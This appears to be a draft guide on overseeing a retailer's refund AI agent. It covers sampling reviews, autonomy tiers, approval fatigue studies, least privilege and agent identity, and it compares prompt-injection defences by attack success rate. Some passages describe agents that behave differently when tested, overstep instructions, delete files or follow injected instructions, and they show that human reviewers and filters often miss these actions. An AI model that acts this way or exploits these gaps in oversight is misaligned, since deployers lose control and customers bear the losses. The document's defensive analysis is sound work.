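This is still a proposal. Its examples are invented, its pilots with real institutions are only planned, and the draft lists which measures best predict actual incidents as an open research question. It also doesn't cover fairness or whether cyber security is adequate, so a good report wouldn't show that the agent treats customers equally or resists a determined attacker.

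### Measuring an agent in live use

Tests before launch can't cover everything that customers will send, so the retailer has to keep measuring risk after launch, starting with logged trajectories. For each request, it should record the model version, every tool call and its result, anything the software blocked and any decision by a clerk. It should later add the outcome, such as a return or a complaint, so that it can do the outcomes analysis described earlier.

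Staff can then review a random sample, say 200 of the month's 10,000 requests. If 300 of the 10,000 led to fraudulent refunds, as in the earlier example, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only three did, the chance would be about 6%. Random samples are good for estimating common errors, but the retailer also needs to check large payments, new email addresses and groups of similar claims. It should keep separate figures for the two kinds of review, because errors will be much more common among suspicious cases than in the whole queue. Timing also matters, because a review at the end of the month might find the fraud weeks after the money had gone.

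The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that clerks change or reject. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a fall from 4% to 1% could mean that the agent's proposals have improved or that clerks have stopped reading them. IMDA recommends tracking approval times, which can help to distinguish the two. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally inserting wrong proposals that the system will block if a clerk approves them.

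These planted errors also give a rough estimate of what clerks miss. Suppose the retailer inserts 40 in a month and clerks catch 30, or 75%. If the clerks also caught 60 real errors, there were probably about 80 in total, and 20 got through. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. (All these figures are invented.)

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not, such as a request to pay the wrong card that the payment software rejected. Near misses are useful because they are usually more common than harm. If the software normally rejects five such requests a month and rejects 40 in November, someone may be probing the agent, even though the retailer has lost nothing. The count depends on what the software can detect, so a month with no near misses may mean only that the logging has failed.

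Measurements can also become out of date without anyone noticing. A supplier may replace the agent's model, which may change how the agent behaves even if its instructions stay the same. Small samples won't reveal this change. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrong payments from 0.5% to 1%. In 200 requests before the update and 200 after it, the retailer would expect one mistake and then two, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to check about 4,700 requests before the update and as many after it.

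A better method is to keep a fixed set of past requests, run both versions on it several times and examine every case where the results differ. Because both versions receive the same requests, differences between customers can't explain the change. The retailer should do this before the new version handles live payments. It should also update the set periodically, since old requests won't include new products or new kinds of fraud.

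### Risks that nobody can measure well

Some risks have no accepted measure. The most awkward is that an agent may behave differently when tested, which would make every result above less informative about live use. Hsu and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with how many times to repeat a test. Even simple clues can reveal that a task is a test. The Princeton team found that the file names in its GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name, and removed the name.

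The retailer can take similar precautions by making its simulated payment tool return the same messages as the real one and by testing the agent on real customer requests. It can also compare error rates in tests and live use. Similar rates would suggest that the tests are a good guide to everyday mistakes, but the retailer still wouldn't know how the agent behaves in rare situations that came up in neither.

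Other risks are hard to measure for different reasons. Nobody can count attacks that haven't been invented yet. Tests of individual agents can miss what happens when several work together, and researchers don't yet know how to combine evidence about separate components without overstating confidence in the whole system. A deployer can put a monetary value on a wrongly refused refund but has no obvious way to value the distress it causes the customer.

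As NIST's framework recommends, the retailer should record these risks anyway. A useful entry states that there is no measure and gives the evidence that exists. For the refund agent, it might say:

- Risk: the agent makes fewer mistakes in tests than in live use.
- Accepted measure: none.
- Evidence: three wrong payments in 1,000 replayed requests and four in 1,000 live ones, a difference that could be chance.
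- Assumption: test results apply to live use.
- If the assumption is wrong: the payment software still limits each refund to $200 unless a clerk approves more.
- Owner and next review: the head of payments, in three months or at the next model update.

A retailer can sometimes make a decision without knowing the probability of fraud, by working out how high it would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier invented figures, managers accept average losses of up to $6,000 a month, and routine mistakes cost $2,400 a month once a clerk took over orders with several items, which leaves $3,600 for fraud. Under the $200 cap, a successful fraud would cost $60,000, so the agent stays within the limit as long as the chance of one is below 6% a month. Nobody can measure that chance, but managers can discuss whether it is plausibly below 6% and record their reasons. If hired testers got the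 agent to pay false claims within an afternoon, managers would struggle to argue that it was.

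## How much autonomy should an agent have, and when must a person approve?

An agent can safely have more freedom for some actions than for others, so the retailer doesn't need to set one level of autonomy for the whole refund queue. An autonomy tier specifies which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it must never take. An approval gate is the point where the agent must wait for that approval. Recent studies show that people often approve actions they should have stopped, so a deployer should use gates sparingly and check that they work.

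### What the tiers look like

Hsu and colleagues propose five tiers for agents in finance. The refund examples below are invented.

| Tier | What the agent does | In the refund queue | Who takes over if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests | Summarises a claim for a clerk | Nobody needs to, since the clerk does the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions on request | Drafts an email that the clerk edits and sends | The clerk |
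| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves each important one | Prepares a refund and waits | The clerk |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at set triggers | Pays ordinary claims and hands over suspicious ones | The clerk, after a handover |
| T4 | Handles the whole task without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | Pays small claims to the original card | Software, which brings the agent to a safe stop and notifies a person |

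An agent whose limits nobody has specified gets no tier. Hsu and colleagues call it "unprofiled" and treat this as a problem to fix.

The tier depends on what people do, as well as on the software's settings. If the approval log shows that clerks accept everything within moments, Hsu and colleagues would classify a supposed T2 agent as T3. The retailer therefore can't lower its agent's tier just by adding an "approve" button. Hsu and colleagues also argue that a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person to step in.

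### What should decide the tier?

Severity and reversibility are the obvious criteria to start with. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. A draft is fully reversible, an email to a customer is hard to reverse, and a completed payment is irreversible. By that measure alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval.

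An agent's access to data can change that judgement. An agent that can read every customer's record could leak thousands of home addresses without making a payment. Exposure to untrusted material matters too, so the retailer could reasonably give more freedom to an agent that works only from the warehouse's own scans of returned goods than to one that reads customers' emails.

Small, repeated errors are easier to overlook. If the agent misreads a new policy and underpays each customer by $5, no single mistake would worry a manager, but 10,000 of them a month would cost customers $50,000.

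These factors also make one another worse. EchoLeak, for example, depended on combining three abilities, each of which a reviewer might have accepted on its own.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to turn such judgements into rules. Software first blocks anything on a "deny" list, then allows anything on an "allow" list, and sends whatever is left to a person. The retailer's rules might be:

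| Rule | Refund agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Never | Pay a different card, change a customer's record, alter its own limits |
| Alone | Look up the customer's own order, refund up to $200 to the original card |
| With approval | Refund more than $200, handle an order with several items, do anything else not listed |

The order matters because the software blocks a $60 refund to a different card before it reaches the "allow" list, where it would be small enough to pass. A clerk can still deal with an expired card personally. The last entry sends any action nobody foresaw to a person by default, although many such cases could overwhelm the clerks.

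### Tracing risks to capabilities

Two published methods offer a more systematic assessment. Confusingly, both use the abbreviation ARC. The earlier one is the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, wrote for organisations with a central team that oversees many agents. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. For the refund agent, the method would go like this:

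1. List the parts of the system. Its components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. Its design covers how agents connect, what they can access and how people monitor them. Its capabilities are what it can do, such as making business transactions and sending official messages.
2. Look up the risks linked to each part in a register. The published draft lists 46, including transactions outside an agent's approved limits. The causes fall into three groups: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
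3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, in this particular organisation.
4. Keep the risks that meet the organisation's minimum scores for both.
5. Apply the safeguards linked to those risks. Some are mandatory, some are standard but adaptable, and others are best practice for high-risk systems.
6. Judge the residual risk, and add safeguards if it is still too high.

In one example, 38 risks applied to a hypothetical research assistant. Ten met the minimum scores, and these led to 17 safeguards. Starting from capabilities instead of individual tools saves work, because a retailer could change payment providers without redoing its whole assessment of the risks of making payments.

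The register's safeguards for transactions include allowing the agent only to propose payments, which separate software then carries out, and requiring the user's confirmation before any transaction. Asking the user makes sense when the agent spends the user's own money, but a fraudster seeking a refund from a retailer's agent would confirm it. The retailer would need a clerk to confirm the refund instead.

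The fourth step can also discard the risk of a rare catastrophe. The research assistant's minimum scores were 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Suppose the retailer used the same minimums and scored the $600,000 fraud at 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, since it had only a 2% chance each month. The fourth step would then remove the fraud from the list. A sensible correction is to keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

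### Classifying the refund agent with TrustX

The other method gives an agent an overall risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny it gets, not which actions it may take. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to twelve dimensions. They refer to a "weighting formula", but the calculation is a plain average:

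average = sum of the scores ÷ number of dimensions that apply

An agent is in Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3, or if people can only watch it work. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on everything. Here is one way to score the refund agent:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | Acts alone on small claims, but staff can step in |
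| Decision scope | 1 | Decides one claim at a time |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | A wrong lookup can lead to a wrong payment |
| Action authority | 3 | Carries out payments |
| System reach | 2 | Uses several internal systems |
| Blast radius | 3 | Deals with the public |
| Persistence | 2 | Remembers the current conversation |
| Reversibility | 3 | Cannot take back payments or emails |
| Control authority | 1 | Directs no other agents |
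| Data sensitivity | 3 | Reads personal data, which many countries regulate |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | Does not combine data across customers |
| Data egress paths | 3 | Can email people outside the company |

The scores add up to 26, which divided by 12 is about 2.17. The agent is in Tier 3 because five of its scores are 3. The recommended controls for this tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and the board may have to approve the launch.

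An agent's tier can depend heavily on who scores it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. They put a typical transaction agent in Tier 2, with an average score of 1.25. They describe such agents as executing payments, yet score them 1 for action authority, which their rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". They also score the agents' actions as fully reversible.

Apart from the separate rules on autonomy, an agent's tier is its highest score. The average never decides the tier, because any score of 3 puts an agent in Tier 3, any score of 2 puts it in at least Tier 2, and an agent with only 1s can't average 1.5.

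This is a good thing because averages and weighted sums can hide a single catastrophic weakness. Suppose an agent scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility because it can permanently delete the company's database. Its average is 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.17. Tripling the weight on reversibility raises the average only to 20 ÷ 14, or about 1.43, which is still below 1.5. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a decision-support system averages 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

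Another drawback of using the highest score is that an agent with one serious weakness gets the same tier as an agent with ten. Four of the seven example agents are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept is in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues answer the objection that this could discourage useful products by arguing that finding serious risks early gives developers time to add safeguards. That is a fair reply for an agent that can delete a database, but if most agents need board approval, the board will probably start approving them without much thought.

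The tier is also little help in setting the refund agent's limits. Cutting its maximum payment from $2,000 to $200 would leave all twelve scores unchanged, as would doubling the number of requests. No dimension covers exposure to untrusted material. Even if a clerk approved every refund, the agent would stay in Tier 3 because it deals with the public. The retailer could use TrustX to decide how thoroughly to review the agent before launch, and could sort individual actions separately.

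### What does approval cost?

At two minutes each, approving all 10,000 refund requests would take about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time clerks. If 8% of requests exceed $100, approving only those would take about 27 hours. If 3% exceed $200, a gate at $200 would take ten hours. (These figures are invented.)

Lowering the gate from $200 to $100 would therefore take about 17 more hours a month, or roughly $420 at $25 an hour. In the earlier fraud example, it would cut the loss from a successful fraud from $60,000 to $30,000, which lowers the expected loss from $1,200 to $600 a month. The $600 saving is more than the $420 cost, so the lower gate looks just worth having.

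But this calculation assumes that clerks stop every fraudulent claim above the gate. If they usually approve whatever the agent proposes, a fraudster has no reason to keep claims below the gate.

### How well do people review an agent's actions?

In the largest recent test, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to review each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

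Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Still, the decline over a session suggests that a clerk with 800 refunds to approve could also do worse as the work goes on.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better but still unreliable review among 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three arrangements:

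- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.
- People who saw only the actions that a model had flagged blocked 53.9%. The model had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so the misses were human decisions.
- People who set their own rules in advance blocked only about 40%. For each type of action, such as spending money, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

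Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is understandable. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. People in all three groups reported feeling in control. No real money or data was at stake. The comparison with the third group is less certain because Yan assigned some later participants to it instead of randomising them.

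The two studies don't give a general catch rate for human reviewers, because their tasks were specific. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of 18 everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers read technical commands, sometimes more than 50 of them. The retailer would have to measure its own clerks' catch rate, for example with the planted errors described earlier.

Two biases can make human review worse. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. To reduce anchoring, the approval screen for large refunds could show the clerk the claim and the order first, and the agent's recommendation only after the clerk has decided.

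Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its opening example, which is based on modelling rather than a test with people, a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day produces worse results than one that sends five.

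Requests can also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. For instance, a request might name a script without showing that it deletes files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some cases involved both).

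Data from everyday use is consistent with this. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably about taste, not safety, but people seem to engage more with a few substantial decisions than with hundreds of small ones.

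Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with active monitoring, which is possible for a programmer watching one agent but not for a clerk overseeing thousands of refund conversations.

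### Does accountability require a person in the loop?

Many official frameworks ask for human approval of high-stakes actions, partly so that someone is answerable for them. A person can also notice problems the rules don't cover, such as a claim that meets every condition but makes no sense. Critics reply that routine approval soon becomes a formality, and that people are better protected by limits on what agents can do, checks on a sample of their actions, and the ability to reverse mistakes. Anthropic argues that supervisors need to be able to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI says in Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) that the bigger challenge is containing the damage from a wrong decision.

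The critics are right about most refunds. A clerk who has two minutes per claim and approves nearly all of them may take the blame for a bad payment that they had little chance of preventing. The retailer can instead hold the head of payments accountable for setting the agent's limits and checking that they work, which fits the Singapore framework's advice to divide responsibility among several roles. Clerks can then review a random sample of refunds, along with any suspicious ones, during the overnight hold.

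Even a weak reviewer can help against a repeated fraud. Suppose clerks have the testers' 13.6% chance of catching each fraudulent $2,000 claim, independently of the others. On average, about six claims would get through before a clerk caught one, costing the retailer roughly $13,000. If that clerk then searched for similar claims, the retailer could avoid most of the $600,000 loss. But if all the claims used the same convincing story, clerks might miss every one.

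This doesn't work for a single irreversible action. If an agent asks to delete a database and the reviewer misses the danger, the reviewer has no second chance to stop it. Software should block such actions wherever possible, and the few that remain should go to a reviewer with enough time and information to refuse them. Anthropic benefits when people let its agents run for longer, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

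Approval gates also tend to cover payments but not refusals. If the refund agent needs approval to pay a claim but can reject one alone, the gate may protect the retailer's money at the customer's expense. Having a person approve every refusal in advance would take a lot of time. A reasonable alternative is to let customers ask a clerk to review a rejected claim, since a wrong refusal is usually easy to reverse if someone notices it.

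Many companies avoid the hardest questions about autonomy by giving agents easy work. In a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys and HfS Research, which Business Standard reported in September, almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

### When should an agent move up or down?

A high approval rate is a poor reason to remove an approval step, because the clerks may be approving requests without reading them. The retailer needs evidence that doesn't depend on their approvals.

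Suppose the retailer wants to let the agent pay claims on multi-item orders without a clerk's approval. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's decisions could review 300 randomly chosen such claims, which would take about ten hours at two minutes each. If the agent made no serious errors on them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its serious error rate. The retailer can then decide whether it can tolerate that rate at its normal volume.

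That sample would show little about fraud, so testers should also try to trick the agent while it operates at the proposed tier. Staff should rehearse stopping the agent and cancelling held payments. If the results are good, the retailer can give the agent more autonomy for this type of claim only, perhaps with a lower limit at first.

Moving an agent back to a lower level of autonomy should take much less evidence than moving it up. It is enough that something has changed that would make the reliability report described earlier expire, such as a new model or the loss of a safeguard. For Hsu and colleagues, the reasons also include a new kind of work, a more consequential type of action, a new owner and new ways for agents to delegate to one another.

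The retailer should also restrict the agent after a serious incident or an unexplained jump in near misses. It should do so before investigating, because a few days of slower refunds usually do less harm than a continuing fraud.

The retailer also has reason to act if the clerks miss most planted errors, because the agent then has more autonomy in practice than its tier allows, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. The retailer could send the clerks fewer and clearer requests, or accept that the approval gate doesn't work and lower the amount the agent can pay.

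Moving back also requires staff time. A retailer that normally spends ten hours a month on approvals can't suddenly find 333 hours. It should decide in advance which claims would wait, which clerks it could borrow from other teams, and which refunds simple rules could handle without the agent.

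## Which technical safeguards reduce the risk, and by how much?

If clerks miss many of the bad refunds they review, the retailer has to rely more on software. Technical safeguards can make failures rarer, smaller or reversible. Most deployers need all three kinds of safeguard, because no filter stops every attack, a cap on the size of each loss doesn't limit how often losses happen, and nobody can take back a leaked address.

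| Effect on failures | Typical safeguards | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer | Clearer instructions, input filters, separating trusted from untrusted text | Mark the customer's email as material to read, not instructions to follow |
| Smaller | Least privilege, caps, isolated environments | Pay no more than $100 at a time and open only the order in question |
| Reversible | Staged changes, backups, delayed payment | Hold refunds overnight before paying them |

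### What a cap changes

Suppose the refund agent makes 100 unauthorised refunds a month, the 1% rate that 300 clean tests could barely rule out. With a $2,000 limit on each, the retailer could lose up to $200,000. With a $100 cap, it could lose up to $10,000. The agent fails just as often in both cases, because the cap is in the payment software and doesn't affect the model. (These figures and the others worked on the refund agent below are invented.)

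A fraudster can also get around a cap on each refund by claiming more refunds, since 2,000 refunds of $100 cost as much as 100 refunds of $2,000. The retailer therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well. If the agent normally pays out $14,000 a day, a daily limit of $18,000 would mean a fraudster could take about $4,000 before the software stopped paying and sent the remaining requests to clerks. Someone still has to investigate when the agent reaches the limit, because otherwise the same fraud could take $120,000 over 30 days.

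A daily limit can also hold up honest customers, so it should rise after Christmas, when returns increase. Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders* recommends capping spending, running time and the number of tools an agent can use in sequence. Those caps limit a different loss, the computing bill from an agent that keeps repeating the same steps.

### Least privilege in practice

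The retailer can limit the agent's access partly by designing the agent's tools to restrict what it can do. If the payment tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and finds the original card itself, the agent cannot name a different card. Hsu and colleagues recommend the same approach for company platforms where staff build their own agents. They write that actions outside the permitted set should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy".

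Koch argues that checks on individual actions usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. They work better once the deployer has narrowed the agent's access. For example, a list of approved suppliers is much easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools than on one that can also write to the finance database.

Giving agents narrower tasks also seems to reduce the risk. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, includes banking tasks that leave different amounts to the agent's judgement. With no defence, attacks on one model succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

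Many developers don't appear to write down permission limits for their coding agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in public software projects. Fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that automate building and testing software. Madatha calls the comparison only indicative, because the program that searched for these declarations was unreliable. Developers can also set an agent's permissions outside these files.

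### Why an agent needs its own identity

Companies often give software a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. When a new agent has to launch quickly, the easiest option is to let it use an existing one. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that gets broad permissions this way. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed its authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approved the changes automatically.

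A shared account usually has every permission that any of its users needs. Its logs record what the account did, but not which program was using it. It is also hard to switch off quickly. If the refund agent shared an account with the warehouse software, disabling the account at night to stop a fraud could also stop the next morning's deliveries.

NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes making each identity short-lived and linking it to facts that software can verify, such as a digital signature of the agent's current code and model. Software would recheck these facts at every critical operation, so if someone replaced the model without approval, the agent could no longer make payments, for example.

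For one refund, this could work as follows:

1. A customer logs in and asks for a refund on a $60 kettle.
2. The retailer's identity service checks that the agent is on its register and issues a credential for this request. The credential names the agent, the customer and the order, allows one refund of up to $60 and expires after ten minutes. The $60 comes from the order record, not from the customer's message.
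3. The agent presents the credential with every tool call. The order system shows it that order and no others.
4. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the service issues another credential. This one names both agents and allows nothing that the original didn't.
5. The service cancels both credentials when the request closes.

Someone who stole the credential could trigger at most one $60 refund on the kettle. The record of who passed work to whom also helps in the earlier recall example. When the stock agent asks for thousands of refunds, the refund agent's software can use that record to check whether anyone with authority over refunds approved the request.

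Verifying an agent's identity doesn't ensure that it acts correctly. Bain points out that an agent can still do serious damage within its permissions. A properly identified refund agent can also still accept a false claim.

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked industry how to identify agents and whether existing standards need to change. Booth (2026) continued this work on 27 October in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on how to design the systems that manage these identities. The post imposes no requirements, so a retailer can't treat a supplier's claim to follow the tenets as a certification.

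A September draft on the website of the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, proposes a common format for recording what an agent is authorised to do. Each authorisation would state spending caps, permitted actions and an expiry time, and another company's system could check these without contacting the issuer. According to the draft, no current IETF standard covers this combination.

The retailer will need something similar when customers send their own agents. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), warned consumers in November against sharing financial logins with agents because safeguards are still too weak. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank can't give it narrower permissions. MAS plans a common "know your agent"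 protocol to let customers' agents and financial institutions exchange trusted information.

### Checking each action before it happens

Runtime policy enforcement means that software outside the model compares each proposed tool call with written rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built a prototype. "Deontic" refers to what someone may, must or must not do. If the retailer used this design, the kettle refund would go through these steps:

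1. The model produces a request to refund $60 on the kettle order.
2. The enforcement software intercepts the request and reduces it to an actor, an action and a resource, which here are the refund agent, "pay refund" and the order. It discards any credentials from issuers that the rules don't trust.
3. A policy engine looks for rules that apply. One permits refunds of up to $100 to the original card, and none forbids this one.
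4. The software lets the payment go ahead. The permission comes with an obligation to tell the warehouse within an hour to expect the broken kettle. If nobody does so in time, the software alerts a member of staff.
5. The software records the decision, the rule behind it and the version of the rules in force.

The model has no part in the decision. The software would have blocked the refund if no rule had permitted it or if the policy engine had crashed.

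The design mainly adds obligations to ordinary access rules, which can only permit or forbid actions. The retailer can also state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. For example, a rule that recalled products are always refundable could override one against refunds after 30 days. Rules can also cover categories of products, so a ban on refunds for opened hygiene products would apply to a new brand of electric toothbrush without anyone editing the rule.

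In early measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The prototype doesn't yet check the digital signatures on credentials, and its log isn't designed to reveal tampering. Joshi and colleagues gave examples of what their rules can express, but didn't measure how many harmful actions the rules prevent.

A check like this can still miss harm that builds up over several actions, such as the split purchase described earlier. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), an open specification, addresses this by keeping a record of the session and checking each new action against that record.

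### Singapore's proposal for finance

MAS published a white paper on such checks on 3 July 2026, together with financial institutions and technology companies. Its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), has four components, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The first verifies that the agent is on the institution's register. A controls repository holds the rules, which can come from law, company policy or the user's own instructions. A "disposition engine" applies the rules to each proposed action, and an audit log records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

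SAFR allows more outcomes than the prototype's permission or refusal. The engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or "observe" it, which means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that the engine weighs: reversibility, the amount of money, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is. The retailer might apply them like this:

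| Proposed action | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 to the original card | Execute | Small and routine |
| Refund $90 on a customer's third claim this month | Observe | Small but unusual |
| Refund $1,400 for a laptop | Escalate | Large and hard to recover |
| Refund any amount to a different card | Deny | Outside the agent's authority |

The agent must submit a structured record with each proposal, stating what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Boksic, the white paper warns that a manipulated agent could submit a false record that is internally consistent. The software should therefore take the amount and card from the retailer's own systems. This conclusion is sound, although it benefits Boksic's employer, Treblle, which sells software that monitors such traffic.

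According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can build SAFR into an agent or place a gateway in front of the systems the agent uses. A retailer that bought its agent would probably need the gateway because it couldn't rewrite the product. Companies including Mastercard, Visa and OCBC contributed use cases. The framework creates no duties, even for banks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

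### How much do defences lower attack rates?

An agent that refuses every task can't be hijacked, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a defence is useful. *ActGuard* (2026) therefore measures how often the agent completes its task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used similar measures to test 13 defences against indirect prompt injection, alone and in combination. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and did tasks from AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used in its hijacking tests. The study tested each of the 66 setups in 40 runs without an attack and 240 runs with one.

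| Defences | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Average time, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 15 seconds |
| Mark the boundaries of outside text; restrict tools | 77.5% | 75% | 0.4% | 23 seconds |
| Rewrite outside text; extract the relevant parts | 50% | 46.3% | 11.3% | 250 seconds |
| Check proposed actions; clean tool results | 50% | 46.3% | 0% | 935 seconds |
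| Four defences together | 5% | 7.1% | 0% | 11 seconds |

Combining boundary markers with a tool filter was clearly the best of these. It stopped nearly all the attacks with little loss of usefulness, and cut the amount of text the models processed by 40%. The setup with four defences stopped every attack but completed only two of the 40 ordinary tasks.

Chen and colleagues traced 30 of that setup's 38 failures to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence might reword a request so that the next could no longer match the request to the action it was checking. Fixing these conflicts raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, which is far too low for a refund queue. A deployer therefore has to test its defences together, even if each works well alone.

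The attack rates in the table are for standard attacks. When the researchers tailored attacks to the defences in use, the two-defence and four-defence setups each let 8% through. *AutoDojo* found a similar pattern with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. An input filter reduced the success of standard attacks to zero, but ordinary task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

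Another approach is to decide, before the agent reads anything from outside, which tools it needs. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a model write a plan from the user's request and a list of available tools. Ordinary code then compared every tool call with the plan. In one example, a user asks who is attending an event, and the calendar entry contains a planted instruction to email a stranger. The code blocks the email because sending email isn't in the plan.

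Shavit applied the check to recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- With no check, 45.7% of attacks succeeded.
- With the full check, 3.3% succeeded, but the code also flagged 40% of harmless tasks.
- A looser version, which let the agent look up the user's own data freely and ignored the order of steps, let 4.3% of attacks through. It held up at least one call in 27.6% of harmless tasks.
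- Adding a second model to review the flagged calls reduced that 27.6% to 21.1%. The reviewer never saw the outside text, and it didn't release any of the harmful calls.
- A simpler filter, in which a model selects the tools for each task, let 6.5% of attacks through without reducing the agent's usefulness.

Most of the protection came from the list of permitted tools. These rates hold only if a blocked agent doesn't find another route to the same harm. Shavit also ran a small live test with a current agent, but no attack succeeded even without the check, so the test couldn't show whether the check helped.

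Defences can also help an agent complete more tasks. Koch cites research in which checks on each step reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10%. Boundary markers and the tool filter helped Chen and colleagues' agent finish more of its tasks under attack.

None of these results applies directly to the refund agent, because the studies assume an honest user and a third-party attacker, while a customer requesting a refund may be the attacker. The retailer should therefore base the list of permitted actions on its own policy rather than the customer's message.

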